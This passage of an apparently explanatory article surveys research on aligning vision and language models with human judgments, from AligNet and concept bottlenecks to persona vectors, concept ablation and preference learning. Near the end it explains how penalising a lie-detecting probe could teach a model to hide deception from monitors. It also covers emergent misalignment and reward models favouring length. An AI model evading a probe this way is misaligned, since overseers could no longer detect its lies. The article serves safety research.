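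The small number of pictures is probably not the whole explanation. AligNet kept most of its benefit for one-shot accuracy with a hundredth of the pictures or a hundredth of the triplets (100,000, far fewer than the 4.70 million in THINGS). The choice of triplets matters more. AligNet did substantially worse with triplets drawn at random, as the THINGS triplets were. A random triplet can resemble another of Lampinen and Greff's examples, lemons, a red telephone booth and a gazelle. People disagree about that one, so triplets like it may teach a network little about how people group things.

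### Agreement with people

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on a new dataset called Levels, in which 473 people judged triplets of ImageNet pictures. Coarse triplets show three different categories, and fine triplets show three pictures from the same category. Class-boundary triplets show two pictures from one category and one from another. Five people judged each triplet, and a model's score is the share of triplets on which it matches their majority answer.

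| | Coarse | Fine | Class boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students before AligNet | 35–57% | 41–63% | 70–94% |
| Students after AligNet | 66–69% | 59–63% | 93–94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 61.3% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 55.0% | 58.8% | 89.2% |
| Human agreement | 61.92% | 65.92% | 89.21% |

Scores improved most on coarse distinctions, where the largest ImageNet classifier rose from 35.45%, barely above guessing, to 68.60%, the best of any student. Ordinary classifiers already did well at class boundaries, as expected, since they are trained to tell categories apart. But that training does little to make them represent a dog as more like a fish than like a chair.

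The gains on fine distinctions were smaller, and no student reached the level of human agreement. DINOv1 had the best score before training, 62.92%, and its score did not change. THINGS has only one picture per object, so it contains almost no information about differences within a category, and Muttenthaler and colleagues were surprised to see any improvement on fine distinctions.

The two Gemini models, which were current in 2025, take both pictures and text, and the researchers asked them the odd-one-out question in words. On coarse triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than any of the students had before AligNet, but not as well as they did afterwards. By then the students had trained on ten million odd-one-out problems, while the Gemini models had no special training for the task. The result is therefore stronger evidence that targeted training helps than that one kind of model is better.

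On coarse triplets and class boundaries, the students scored higher than human agreement, which is possible because of how the researchers computed it. They held out one of the five people, checked whether that person matched the majority of the other four, and repeated this for each person. Suppose four people choose the starfish and one chooses the cat. Each of the four matches the majority of the others, but the fifth doesn't, so human agreement is 80%. A model that chooses the starfish scores 100%.

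A student can therefore predict the group's answer better than a typical member does, because it lacks that person's idiosyncrasies. This doesn't make it more human than people, and even the best student disagreed with the majority on 31% of coarse triplets.

The students also became uncertain about the same triplets that people did. Before AligNet, a student's uncertainty on coarse triplets had almost no relation to how long people took to answer (rank correlations between −0.01 and 0.18). Afterwards, the correlations were between 0.48 and 0.51.

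### How much of this came from people?

Some of the improvement could come from SigLIP, the network inside the teacher, and not from human judgments. To separate the two, Muttenthaler and colleagues also trained students to copy SigLIP without the adapter. In another comparison they left each student's weights alone and fitted only an adapter to the THINGS judgments. The results on coarse triplets were:

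| Student | Original | Copying SigLIP without the adapter | Own adapter only | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classifier (ViT-B) | 36.10% | 56.15% | 40.96% | 67.72% |
| CapPa | 42.99% | 53.55% | 66.73% | 66.06% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 49.37% | 66.09% | 68.56% |
| SigLIP (smaller version) | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.17% | 68.47% |

Of the 32 points the classifier gained, 20 came from copying SigLIP, a network that had learned from people's captions but never from their judgments of which objects are similar.

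For the other three students, an adapter alone did nearly as well as AligNet or slightly better. An adapter can only reweight and mix the numbers a network already computes, so these networks must already have encoded most of what coarse judgments depend on. The human data mainly changed how much each feature counts, as in the earlier example of greenness and the cow. The classifier gained only about 5 points from its adapter, so it either lacked the relevant features or encoded them in a form that a linear adapter couldn't extract. Muttenthaler and colleagues had earlier compared vision networks and found that features related to animals and food were easy to recover, but that agreement with people was weak for features related to sport or royalty, especially in ImageNet models.

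A later test with 49 people gives more direct evidence that the human judgments mattered. It used 200 pairs of pictures, with both pictures in a pair from the same category. These were the pairs whose similarity differed most between the AligNet version of the classifier and the version that had copied SigLIP without the adapter. People rated how similar the two pictures were in content. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the AligNet version's similarities and −0.12 with the other version's. All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that were more similar according to the AligNet version.

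Models may also be able to learn this structure without human judgments. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) describes networks trained from scratch to sort ImageNet pictures into 2 to 64 broad classes. The classes came from automatically clustering the pictures, using their pixels or another network's representations. These networks matched human similarity judgments on the THINGS objects better than any other network in the comparison. This fits the Levels results, since broad groupings were what the ordinary classifiers lacked most.

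Similarity judgments also can't determine individual features. Rotating all of a network's representations together can change every number in them without changing the similarities or the odd-one-out choices. A student could therefore agree with people on every triplet without having any one number that stands for "animal". In practice, agreement with people may still be associated with interpretable features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) reports that vision models that agree with people on coarse similarity tend to have features that people find easier to interpret.

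### Does it help with other tasks?

AligNet improved one-shot classification in 32 of 40 combinations of student model and dataset. The largest gain was for DINOv2 on a set of pet breeds, where accuracy rose to 2.7 times its original value. An example from Muttenthaler and colleagues suggests why one-shot classification improved. The original classifier represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. After AligNet, lizards were closer to other animals, so a single picture of a lizard became a better example of the category "animal".

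However, most of the one-shot gain also appeared in student models that copied SigLIP without the adapter. Human judgments added a small but statistically significant improvement.

They may matter more under distribution shift. In one set of tests, a classifier learns "dog" from some breeds, such as Dalmatians, and then has to recognise others, such as poodles. AligNet improved every student on these tests, including SigLIP-So400m, the network that the teacher was built from. Muttenthaler and colleagues take this last improvement as a sign that the human part of the data contributed. Accuracy also rose by up to 9.5 percentage points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that networks tend to get wrong. These photographs are unaltered, so the result doesn't show that the students can resist the pixel-altering attacks described in earlier sections.

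The paper's results are mixed, although the Max Planck Society's press statement about the work, *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* (2025), says that the aligned models show no loss in performance. One-shot accuracy didn't improve in 8 of the 40 cases. The SigLIP students got slightly worse at recognising corrupted pictures and artistic renditions, such as sketches and sculptures. For SigLIP 2, a newer and stronger network, the effect on such tests was negligible or negative.

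### When similarity training hurts

Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) report clearer losses in *When Does Perceptual Alignment Benefit Vision Representations?* They fine-tuned networks on NIGHTS, a set of 20,000 triplets of computer-generated pictures. For each triplet, people judged which of two pictures looked more like the third, and the set includes only triplets on which all the raters agreed. The pictures in a triplet show roughly the same kind of thing but differ in pose, layout, colour or the number of objects.

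The fine-tuned networks counted objects with lower error than the originals in 35 of 36 comparisons. They were also better at finding a particular item of clothing among 21,438 shop photographs. For one combination of networks, the first result was correct in 23.4% of searches, up from 13.5%.

But 35 of 42 scores on classifying natural pictures fell. DINOv2's accuracy on pet breeds dropped from 95.9% to 89.7%. Sundaram and colleagues suggest that training on overall appearance makes models worse at fine distinctions because pictures that look alike can belong to different categories. For example, two pictures might show dogs of different breeds in the same pose.

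Fine-tuning networks on an equal number of triplets from THINGS made both counting and clothing search worse. THINGS teaches a network to distinguish kinds of object, such as aeroplanes and elephants, which doesn't help it count them. With training on NIGHTS, performance on the clothing task rose quickly at first and declined after about 1,000 steps, though it stayed above the original level.

AligNet and NIGHTS had opposite effects on DINOv2's accuracy with pet breeds. The tests differed, since one used a single labelled picture per class and the other a full training set, but they also used different kinds of human judgment. People sort a random set of objects by category and a set of similar scenes by appearance. The choice of pictures therefore partly determines which features the judgments teach, even though nobody names them.

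### A model of people

The AligNet students learned almost entirely from the teacher's judgments. The adapter extended people's judgments of 1,854 pictures to over a million pictures they had not judged. Where the teacher wrongly predicts people's judgments, the students learn its error from a very large number of examples.

The Levels results are reassuring on this point because they come from new people judging ImageNet pictures, but the improvement varied by category. On an older set of human ratings, AligNet improved agreement about which animals or which cars are similar, but made no apparent difference for fruits, furniture or vegetables. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that THINGS contains fewer of these. The teacher is probably even less reliable for pictures unlike anything in THINGS, such as tumour scans. Radiologists would also judge the similarity of those scans differently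 from ordinary participants.

Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher also has one fixed arrangement of pictures, which cannot reflect differences between people or cultures. This leaves open whose judgments a model should learn. The researchers add that human judgments contain errors and contradictions, so perfect agreement with them may not be desirable.

### Similarity in context

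Even one person's judgments don't fit a single arrangement, because they change with context. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, from April 2026, uses data from an earlier experiment to measure how much this matters. Participants saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. The researchers turned each answer into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six rejected ones. The rejected picture counts as the odd one out, and the central picture is the context.

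One triplet consists of pictures of a dog, a horse-drawn cart and a canoe. When a deer was shown in the centre as context, people picked the canoe as the odd one out, because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals. A model that ignored the context picked the dog, since the cart and the canoe are both vehicles.

To capture this, the researchers computed the similarity of pictures i and j in context c as

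s(i, j | c) = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the pictures' representations and A_c is a table of weights that a small network computes from the context picture. As an invented example, describe each picture by how much it shows an animal and how much it shows a vehicle, with (1, 0) for the dog, (0.6, 0.8) for the cart and (0, 1) for the canoe. With equal weights, the cart's similarity is 0.8 to the canoe and 0.6 to the dog, so the dog is the odd one out. If the deer doubles the weight on animals and halves the weight on vehicles, the similarities become 0.4 and 1.2, and the odd one out is the canoe.

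Including the context improved accuracy by up to 15% over a model that ignored it, and it helped all three networks the researchers tested, both with and without AligNet training. So people's judgments depend on context that AligNet's arrangement leaves out. The experiment probably exaggerates how much context matters in everyday judgments, because the researchers told people to compare everything with the picture in the centre. The model can also reweight any mixture of features, while people seem able to shift their attention only between certain fixed ones.

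The study covers only contexts that a picture can show. The researchers leave goals and recent experience to future work, although goals may matter most in practice. Someone about to cross a river would group the cart with the canoe, whatever animal is standing nearby. A network would have to learn such weights from judgments people make with the goal in mind. Some robotics researchers collect such judgments by asking a robot's users which behaviours are similar for the task at hand.

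## Can a model be taught concepts by name?

Similarity judgments can teach a model features that nobody has named, but professionals often have names for the features they use. A radiologist grading knee arthritis, for example, looks for bone spurs and narrowing of the space inside the joint. If experts label these concepts in the training images, engineers can train a network to predict the labels and base its answer on those predictions.

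### Predicting the concepts before the answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two parts. The first, g, turns a picture x into k numbers, one for each labelled concept. The second, f, computes the answer, f(g(x)), from those numbers alone. The layer holding the k numbers is the bottleneck, because the picture can affect the answer only through it.

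The "joint" version trains both parts at once. For each training picture, with answer y and concept labels c₁ to c_k, the loss is

L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ).

L_Y measures the error in the answer, L_C measures the error in each concept, and λ sets the weight given to the concept errors. When λ is zero, the model is an ordinary network, and its middle numbers need not correspond to the concepts. The "sequential" version trains g on the concept labels alone, freezes it, and then trains f on g's outputs. The "independent" version trains f on the experts' concept labels, so f isn't exposed to g's mistakes until the model is in use.

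As an invented example, suppose a model has to tell a yellow-billed cuckoo from a black-billed one. It gives a photograph 0.2 for "yellow bill", 0.6 for "reddish wings" and 0.3 for "red ring around the eye", and f computes

3 × (yellow bill) + 2 × (reddish wings) − 2 × (red eye ring) − 1.5 = 0.6 + 1.2 − 0.6 − 1.5 = −0.3.

A negative score means black-billed, and −0.3 corresponds to a 43% chance of the yellow-billed species. A birder notices that the bill is yellow but in shadow, and changes the yellow-bill value from 0.2 to 1. The score becomes 2.1, the chance rises to 89%, and the answer changes to yellow-billed without retraining. The correction changes a number inside the model, so the concept needn't cause the outcome being predicted. Koh and colleagues point out that swelling could help a model grade arthritis even if it doesn't cause arthritis.

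The researchers tested the method on 36,369 knee X-rays with 10 concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. In a further test, they pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. They gave each species its own kind of background in training, then shuffled the pairings for the test.

| Model | X-ray error (grades run from 0 to 3) | Bird error | Bird error after the backgrounds changed |
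|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 48.2% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 49.6% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 62.7% |

The bottleneck didn't reduce accuracy on X-rays, but it reduced accuracy somewhat on birds. It helped a lot when the birds' backgrounds changed, though the error rate was still poor, at 48%. The bottleneck helped because many species share an attribute such as black wings, so the attribute appears against many backgrounds in training, while each species appears against only one kind. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary list of concepts to have this effect.

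On X-rays, the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the data to match the ordinary network. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified linear case. As the training set grows, the bottleneck's excess error (the part that better training could remove), divided by the ordinary model's, is at most

((k/d) · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²),

where d is the number of inputs, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the variances of the noise in the answers and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, σ_Y² = 1 and σ_C² = 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.1. So concepts help most when there are few of them and experts label them more reliably than they label the answer.

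Concept labels also taught the networks more about the attributes than ordinary training did. Linear probes fitted to an ordinary bird network got 9.3% of the attributes wrong, compared with 3.1% to 3.4% for the bottleneck models.

The researchers simulated a radiologist's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded ones. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The bird results are probably too optimistic, because the attribute labels were noisy and the researchers gave every bird the majority label for its species. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow counts as black-winged, so a "correction" can reveal something about the species that the photograph doesn't show.

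### When a score carries more than its name

A person reads scores of 0.98 and 0.91 for "yellow bill" as "yes", but the second part of the network can treat them differently. Suppose there are four equally common species. The two with yellow bills score 0.98 and 0.91, and the other two score 0.09 and 0.02. Knowing whether the bill is yellow narrows four species to two, which is one bit of information. Knowing the exact score identifies the species, which takes two bits. The extra bit is leakage, meaning information in a concept's score that the concept's name doesn't cover. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this kind task leakage and defines it as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where I is the information that one quantity gives about another, Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is the true concept and Y is the answer.

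Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the X-rays with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, so that the answer counted far more than the concepts. Replacing the model's predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error, so a radiologist who corrected its concepts would have made it worse. The second part of the network had evidently come to depend on something in the concept scores other than the labeled concepts.

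Leakage can occur without joint training. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports that Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated it in sequential models, where the part that produces the concept scores is never trained on the answer. A network trained only to detect yellow bills will still be more confident about some birds than others, and its confidence may depend on the species or the lighting. The second part of the model can use those differences to predict the answer.

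*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used interpretability methods to find which parts of the input the concept scores responded to, and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful in the input. The bird labels suggest one way this could happen. If every crow has the label "black wings", a network can predict the label from the beak, or from anything else that identifies a crow. A network that did this would predict the label very accurately on similar pictures without having learned to recognise wing colour.

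The simplest fix is to round each score to yes or no before passing it to the second part. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that this weakens leakage but doesn't eliminate it. With 112 attributes, even the pattern of wrong answers can carry information. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), independent training keeps the concepts closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because f trains on true labels and then receives predicted ones.

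Another design, the concept embedding model, gives each concept a list of numbers instead of one, to recover lost accuracy. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) warns that these richer descriptions tend to leak more. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) found the same pattern, though with only one training run per design. It measured how much more the predicted concepts reveal about the answer than the true concepts do. A plain bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model scored 0.098. A different design scored 0.002, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. A low leakage score is therefore not very informative unless the model also uses its concepts.

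### When the list is too short

The listed concepts may also be insufficient for the task. In the bird experiment, the independent model had an error rate of 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for the ordinary network. Missing concepts could explain some of this gap, but so could prediction errors, since the model got 3.4% of the 112 attributes wrong, or nearly four per picture on average. The joint model, which can adjust its concepts to suit the task, closed most of the gap. Some of that improvement may be leakage, because when the list is incomplete, putting extra information into the concept scores can reduce task errors during training.

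Engineers can instead add a side channel, a direct connection from the picture to the answer that carries whatever the concepts leave out. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that some models with such a channel become much less accurate when they have to rely on the concepts alone. Koh and colleagues object that the channel may also carry the listed concepts. In the cuckoo example, suppose a side channel also reacts to the dark-looking bill and adds −3 to the score. After the birder's correction, the total is 2.1 − 3 = −0.9, so the model still answers "black-billed" even though the concept now has the right value.

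Other repairs use the links between concepts. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes one method that predicts concepts in sequence, each depending on the ones before it, and another that models how concepts vary together. If a model has learned that yellow bills rarely occur with red eye rings, it can lower its score for a red ring when someone corrects the bill color to yellow. Combining a side channel with a more expressive concept predictor has made bottleneck models about as accurate as models that leak, and their concept predictions and corrections much more accurate. These methods still require people to choose the concepts and label the data.

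### Labelled concepts inside a language model

A bird guide has perhaps a hundred attributes, but a language model writes about nearly everything. The company Guide Labs tried to build a concept bottleneck for a language model. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a model with 8 billion parameters, about 33,000 labelled concepts and about 100,000 more that the model learned without labels. The company trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). The figures below are the company's own.

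No list of concepts existed for so much text, so Guide Labs built an automated pipeline to create one. According to its June 2026 paper, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the pipeline extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into the 33,000 concepts, which range from broad topics such as politics to tones such as sarcasm. Another model then labelled about 11 billion passages with these concepts.

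For each token, the model's internal numbers h split into three parts:

h = known + unknown + residual.

The known part is a weighted sum of one direction per labelled concept, the unknown part is the same kind of sum for the unlabelled concepts, and the residual is what remains. The score of each possible next token is a linear function of h, so one can compute each concept's contribution exactly. When the model answered a question about putting all one's savings into a single stock, the concepts that contributed most to one passage included "Risk and Danger" (0.017) and "Investing and Capital Markets" (0.011), but also "Small Number Representations" (0.0085).

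Each label records only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage. The model therefore gives each token t a probability k_t for the concept, and training compares the label with 1 − Π(1 − k_t), the chance that at least one token has it. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 ≈ 0.78. To limit leakage, the company replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones every time at the start of training and half the time later. Another term in the loss discouraged the unknown part from duplicating the known one.

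The concepts seem to have reduced performance only slightly. Steerling-8B came within about 10% of the average benchmark score of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. The concept layer accounts for 4% of its parameters. The company also trained smaller models with and without the layer and concluded that it reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow. But the largest of those models used about 1/250 of the computation that went into Steerling-8B, so the claim about large models is an extrapolation.

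In the February announcement, over 84% of the contribution to token scores came from concepts rather than the residual, but that share includes the unknown concepts, which nobody had named. If the known concepts contributed 1 unit, the unknown concepts 7.4 and the residual 1.6, the share would be 84%, although 7.4 of the 8.4 units from concepts would come from unknown ones. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs has since reported that some unknown concepts are easy to interpret, such as British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, and broken Unicode. A person has to examine the others one at a time.

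Steerling-8B also detected labelled concepts with an AUC of 96.2%, meaning a random passage with a concept scored higher than a random passage without it 96.2% of the time. The training labels came from another model, so a high score on such labels mainly shows agreement with that model. A language model also rated how well the tokens each concept promotes fit the concept's name, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5.

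A user can steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal numbers or subtracting it from them. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) starts with a prompt that had led the model to give instructions for explosive devices, identifies the concepts behind the output, and suppresses them to change it. Suppression can have side effects. Subtracting a concept about publishing from the token scores lowered words like "publisher" but raised unrelated ones such as "problem", because their scores had been negatively related to the concept. Guide Labs fixed this by subtracting only the positive contributions. These demonstrations show control over chosen outputs, but they are weaker evidence of how reliably a suppressed concept stays out of everything the model writes.

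### Blocking a concept during fine-tuning

Most language models have no labelled concepts, but researchers can often find directions in their internal activations that correspond to concepts. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) uses such directions to control what a model learns from fine-tuning. One of its cases is emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned to write insecure code also behaves badly in unrelated conversations.

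The method has three steps:

1. Use interpretability tools to find the directions that the model relies on for the unwanted solution, and decide which ones represent concepts it shouldn't use.
2. During fine-tuning, remove those directions from the model's internal numbers. If v is such a direction with length 1, replace h with h − (h · v)v.
3. Fine-tune on the original data. The loss can no longer fall through any use of v, so the model has to fit the data with other concepts.

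For example, if h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the model continues with (0, 4). In the language-model experiments described earlier, when two features predicted the label equally well, the model usually relied on the stronger one. If that feature is blocked, the model may rely on the weaker, intended one instead, even if no training example separates the two.

*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025) tested an early version of the method on two tasks of this kind. In one, gender was a spurious cue, and the method completely eliminated the model's reliance on it. In the other, the model was given two multiple-choice questions and had to learn to answer only the intended one. The method succeeded in 10 of 16 scenarios. With the later version, models also learned to write insecure code without becoming more generally misaligned, and they relied less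 on spurious cues that were present in every fine-tuning example.

The method needs no examples of situations where the model would go wrong. This matters most when a model behaves well in every test and badly afterwards, since developers can't collect corrective examples of a failure they have never seen. But they have to recognise the unwanted concept among the model's internal directions, and they may miss some of the directions it is spread over.

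### Adding a trait so that the model need not learn it

A different method adds the unwanted direction during training instead of removing it. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) applies this method to character traits, mainly evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make things up, but also politeness, apathy, humour and optimism. The researchers tested it on open models, including, according to The Decoder, Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B.

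An automated pipeline starts with a written description of the trait, gets the model to produce responses that show the trait and responses that don't, and records the model's internal numbers for both. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the persona vector as the average for the first group minus the average for the second. If the averages are (2, 1) and (0, 1), the vector is (2, 0). A name and a definition are enough to obtain a direction, but the subtraction keeps every difference between the two groups' averages. If the trait is evil and the evil responses are also more emotional, the vector will partly represent emotion.

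Developers can measure how strongly a model's activations point along the vector, or subtract the vector from them while the model runs. They can also use it to find training data that would shift the trait. In preventative steering, they add the vector during fine-tuning and stop adding it afterwards.

A toy example shows why this could work. Suppose the fine-tuning data fit best when the trait has a strength of 2. The model's weights contribute w, the developers add s with a steering vector, and the loss is (2 − w − s)². Without steering, s is 0 and training moves w from 0 to 2, so the model acquires the trait. With s = 2, the loss is zero at w = 0, so training doesn't change w, and the trait is gone when the developers stop adding the vector. The amount of steering matters, because training would raise w to 0.5 with s = 1.5 and push it to −1 with s = 3. A real model can also change in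 many directions at once, and the data may teach unwanted behaviour that the vector doesn't cover.

Concept ablation would also leave w unchanged in this example, because it removes the trait's effect on the loss. But the model would still fit the data badly, so training would keep pushing it to fit them some other way. Preventative steering removes that pressure by making the model fit the data.

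The same textbook describes later work in which researchers extracted ten persona vectors, one for each end of the five dimensions in a standard psychological model of personality, and controlled several traits at once by adding and subtracting the vectors.

### Does training on a reading spoil the reading?

If researchers could detect a lie from a model's internal numbers, they could penalise the model whenever they detected one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about risks from AI, argued in 2022 that penalising thoughts researchers can read also trains the model to have thoughts that are harder to read. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the practice "the most forbidden technique" in 2025.

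A model with two internal numbers illustrates their argument. A probe reads the first number as the strength of a lie. A lying answer has the values (2, 0), and training penalises the 2. Training can remove the penalty by making the model stop lying, or by moving the same information to the second number, giving (0, 2), while later layers adjust to read it there. The probe reads 0 in both cases, but in the second the model still lies and developers can no longer use the probe to detect it.

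The objection applies most directly to penalties like this one. Neither preventative steering nor concept ablation rewards the model for a low reading, though a model trained with concept ablation might rebuild the blocked concept along another direction to fit its data. In a concept bottleneck, the answer is computed from the scores, so the network can't bypass them unless there is a side channel. The meaning of the scores can still drift, as it did in the X-ray model whose errors grew when researchers corrected its concepts. Of the results above, that one is the clearest experimental support for the objection, because one part of the loss made the scores diverge from the concepts they were named for.

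A forum post about Guide Labs' model, also titled *Steerling-8B*, suggested that the listed concepts might have no causal effect on the model's decisions. The design answers that objection, because the concept scores enter the output through a fixed linear formula, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts match their labels. Guide Labs gives the example of a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. The computed contribution of "sports" would be correct but would still mislead a reader.

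*In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (Byrnes, 2026) accepts the objection for language models as people now train them, but argues that it doesn't hold for every design. Byrnes uses compassion as an example. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so the brain's reward system must respond to something inside the brain's model of the world. Yet people don't generally stop understanding that their friends are suffering. Byrnes attributes this to the brain storing beliefs and desires separately and updating them in different ways. The reward changes what a person wants, while beliefs change to predict events better, so no training signal directly pushes the beliefs to become harder to read.

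He admits that this protection is incomplete, because if a system happens upon a deceptive plan that doesn't set off the alarm, the reward will still reinforce it. His case also rests on an analogy with the brain, but language models don't keep beliefs and desires in separate places. One reader suggested letting the penalty update only the parameters responsible for desires, but added that such parameters might not exist. Another mentioned an experiment that trained a probe for hallucinations together with a small set of extra weights in the model. This training made the model more cautious in its claims, with no other training signal for caution. However, it rewarded accurate detection and didn't penalise the model for what the probe detected.

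*It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* defends studying these methods before anyone relies on them. Its author thinks opponents fear that the research would lead AI companies to adopt the techniques, which would break the tools that safety auditors need. The author thinks quick adoption is unlikely because the companies would have to change highly optimised training systems.

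Researchers can check for the problem by judging success with a measure that was not used in training. The work on concept ablation does this by testing behaviour on new kinds of input instead of checking whether the direction is still active. Developers could also keep one probe out of training and use it only for audits. But if they discard each model that fails and train another until one passes, they are selecting for models that pass the audit, and the probe gradually becomes less reliable even though no gradient ever flowed through it.

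## Do preference judgments teach the features behind them?

Labelling concepts takes time and requires people who know what to label. It's much easier to ask someone which of two outputs is better, and chatbot developers rely heavily on these choices. Like similarity judgments, they might teach a model the features people care about without anyone having to name them.

### From choices to a reward model

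Each record in a typical set of preference data contains a prompt, two responses and the person's choice. Engineers usually fit a reward model to these records with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

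where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, the predicted chance of choosing A is 73%. The loss is again the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual choice, so it is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if they chose B. Only the difference between the scores counts.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a language model then trains on the reward model's scores:

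1. The language model writes a response to a prompt.
2. The reward model scores it.
3. Training makes high-scoring responses more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It treats β · ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of a response y, where π(y) is the probability the model now gives to y, π_ref(y) is the probability it gave before this training, and β is a constant. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made the chosen response 20 times as likely and the rejected one half as likely. Their rewards are then 0.30 and −0.07, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 59% probability that the chosen response is preferred. Further training would raise that probability.

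As in the example of the robot carrying the mug, neither method uses the person's reasons. Someone who chose A because it corrected a false date leaves the same record as someone who chose it for its headings.

### Two explanations for the same choices

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of accuracy and length:

r = w_a · accuracy + w_l · length.

In the training data, the more accurate response is always the longer one, by one unit on each scale, and people choose it 88% of the time. The difference in reward is w_a + w_l, and σ(2) is 88%, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. Weights of (2, 0) describe a person who cares only about accuracy, and (0, 2) a person who cares only about length. More pairs of the same kind wouldn't distinguish the two.

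When people compare a short accurate response with a long inaccurate one, the difference in reward is w_a − w_l. The accuracy weights predict that people will choose the short response 88% of the time, and the length weights predict 12%. One person's choice shifts the odds between the two explanations by a factor of about 7. If enough people see the pair and 88% of them choose the short response, w_a − w_l must be 2. Since w_a + w_l is also 2, the only solution is (2, 0). A 50/50 split would give (1, 1).

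Without such a pair, the outcome depends on how the model represents the two features. If training starts from zero and the features have the same scale, both weights rise to 1. If the model instead represents a difference in length three times as strongly, training ends with weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.6 for length (0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2), because each weight grows in proportion to the difference in its feature. This model gives the short accurate response only a 17% chance of being preferred over the long inaccurate one. Classifiers rely on the stronger of two equally predictive features for much the same reason.

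Training a language model on the reward can make the error much worse. With weights of (1, 1) on accuracy and length, an accurate response of ordinary length might score 1 + 1 = 2. Accuracy can't rise much further, but length can, and a false response of length 10 scores 0 + 10 = 10.

### Would more data help?

In real data, accuracy and length don't always go together, so a large enough dataset contains some pairs that separate them. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such pairs are enough. They analysed DPO for a simple model whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, some that determine how good a response is and some that are spurious. For small differences in reward, they solved for the weights that training reaches with unlimited data.

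With one feature of each kind, scaled so that the average squared difference between the two responses is 1, their solution reduces to

w_l = (2/β) · (μ_l − ρ · μ_a) / (1 − ρ²).

Here μ_a and μ_l are the average amounts by which the chosen response exceeds the rejected one in accuracy and length, and ρ is the correlation between the differences in accuracy and length. With β = 1, μ_a = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, length gets a weight of 0.13 if μ_l is 0.1. If μ_l is 0, the weight is −0.13, so the model penalizes length. This happens because chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, even though the chosen ones are more accurate and more accurate responses tend to be longer.

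The theorem states that the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero if either μ_l or ρ is nonzero. The exception is when μ_l = ρ · μ_a, which is 0.05 in the example. This exception is less unusual than the theorem's wording suggests, because it arises if people choose by accuracy alone and length tends to rise in proportion to accuracy. A correlation between length and accuracy therefore isn't enough to give length any weight in this simple model. However, the calculation assumes that the model measures accuracy perfectly. A real model can measure length precisely but accuracy only roughly, and length then helps predict which response was more accurate. Many raters may also simply like longer responses.

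Moya and colleagues also trained a small neural network on artificial data and tested it with the spurious correlations reversed. It scored about 25%, where guessing gives 50%, and the score stayed there as they increased the training set from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

### Evidence from reward models

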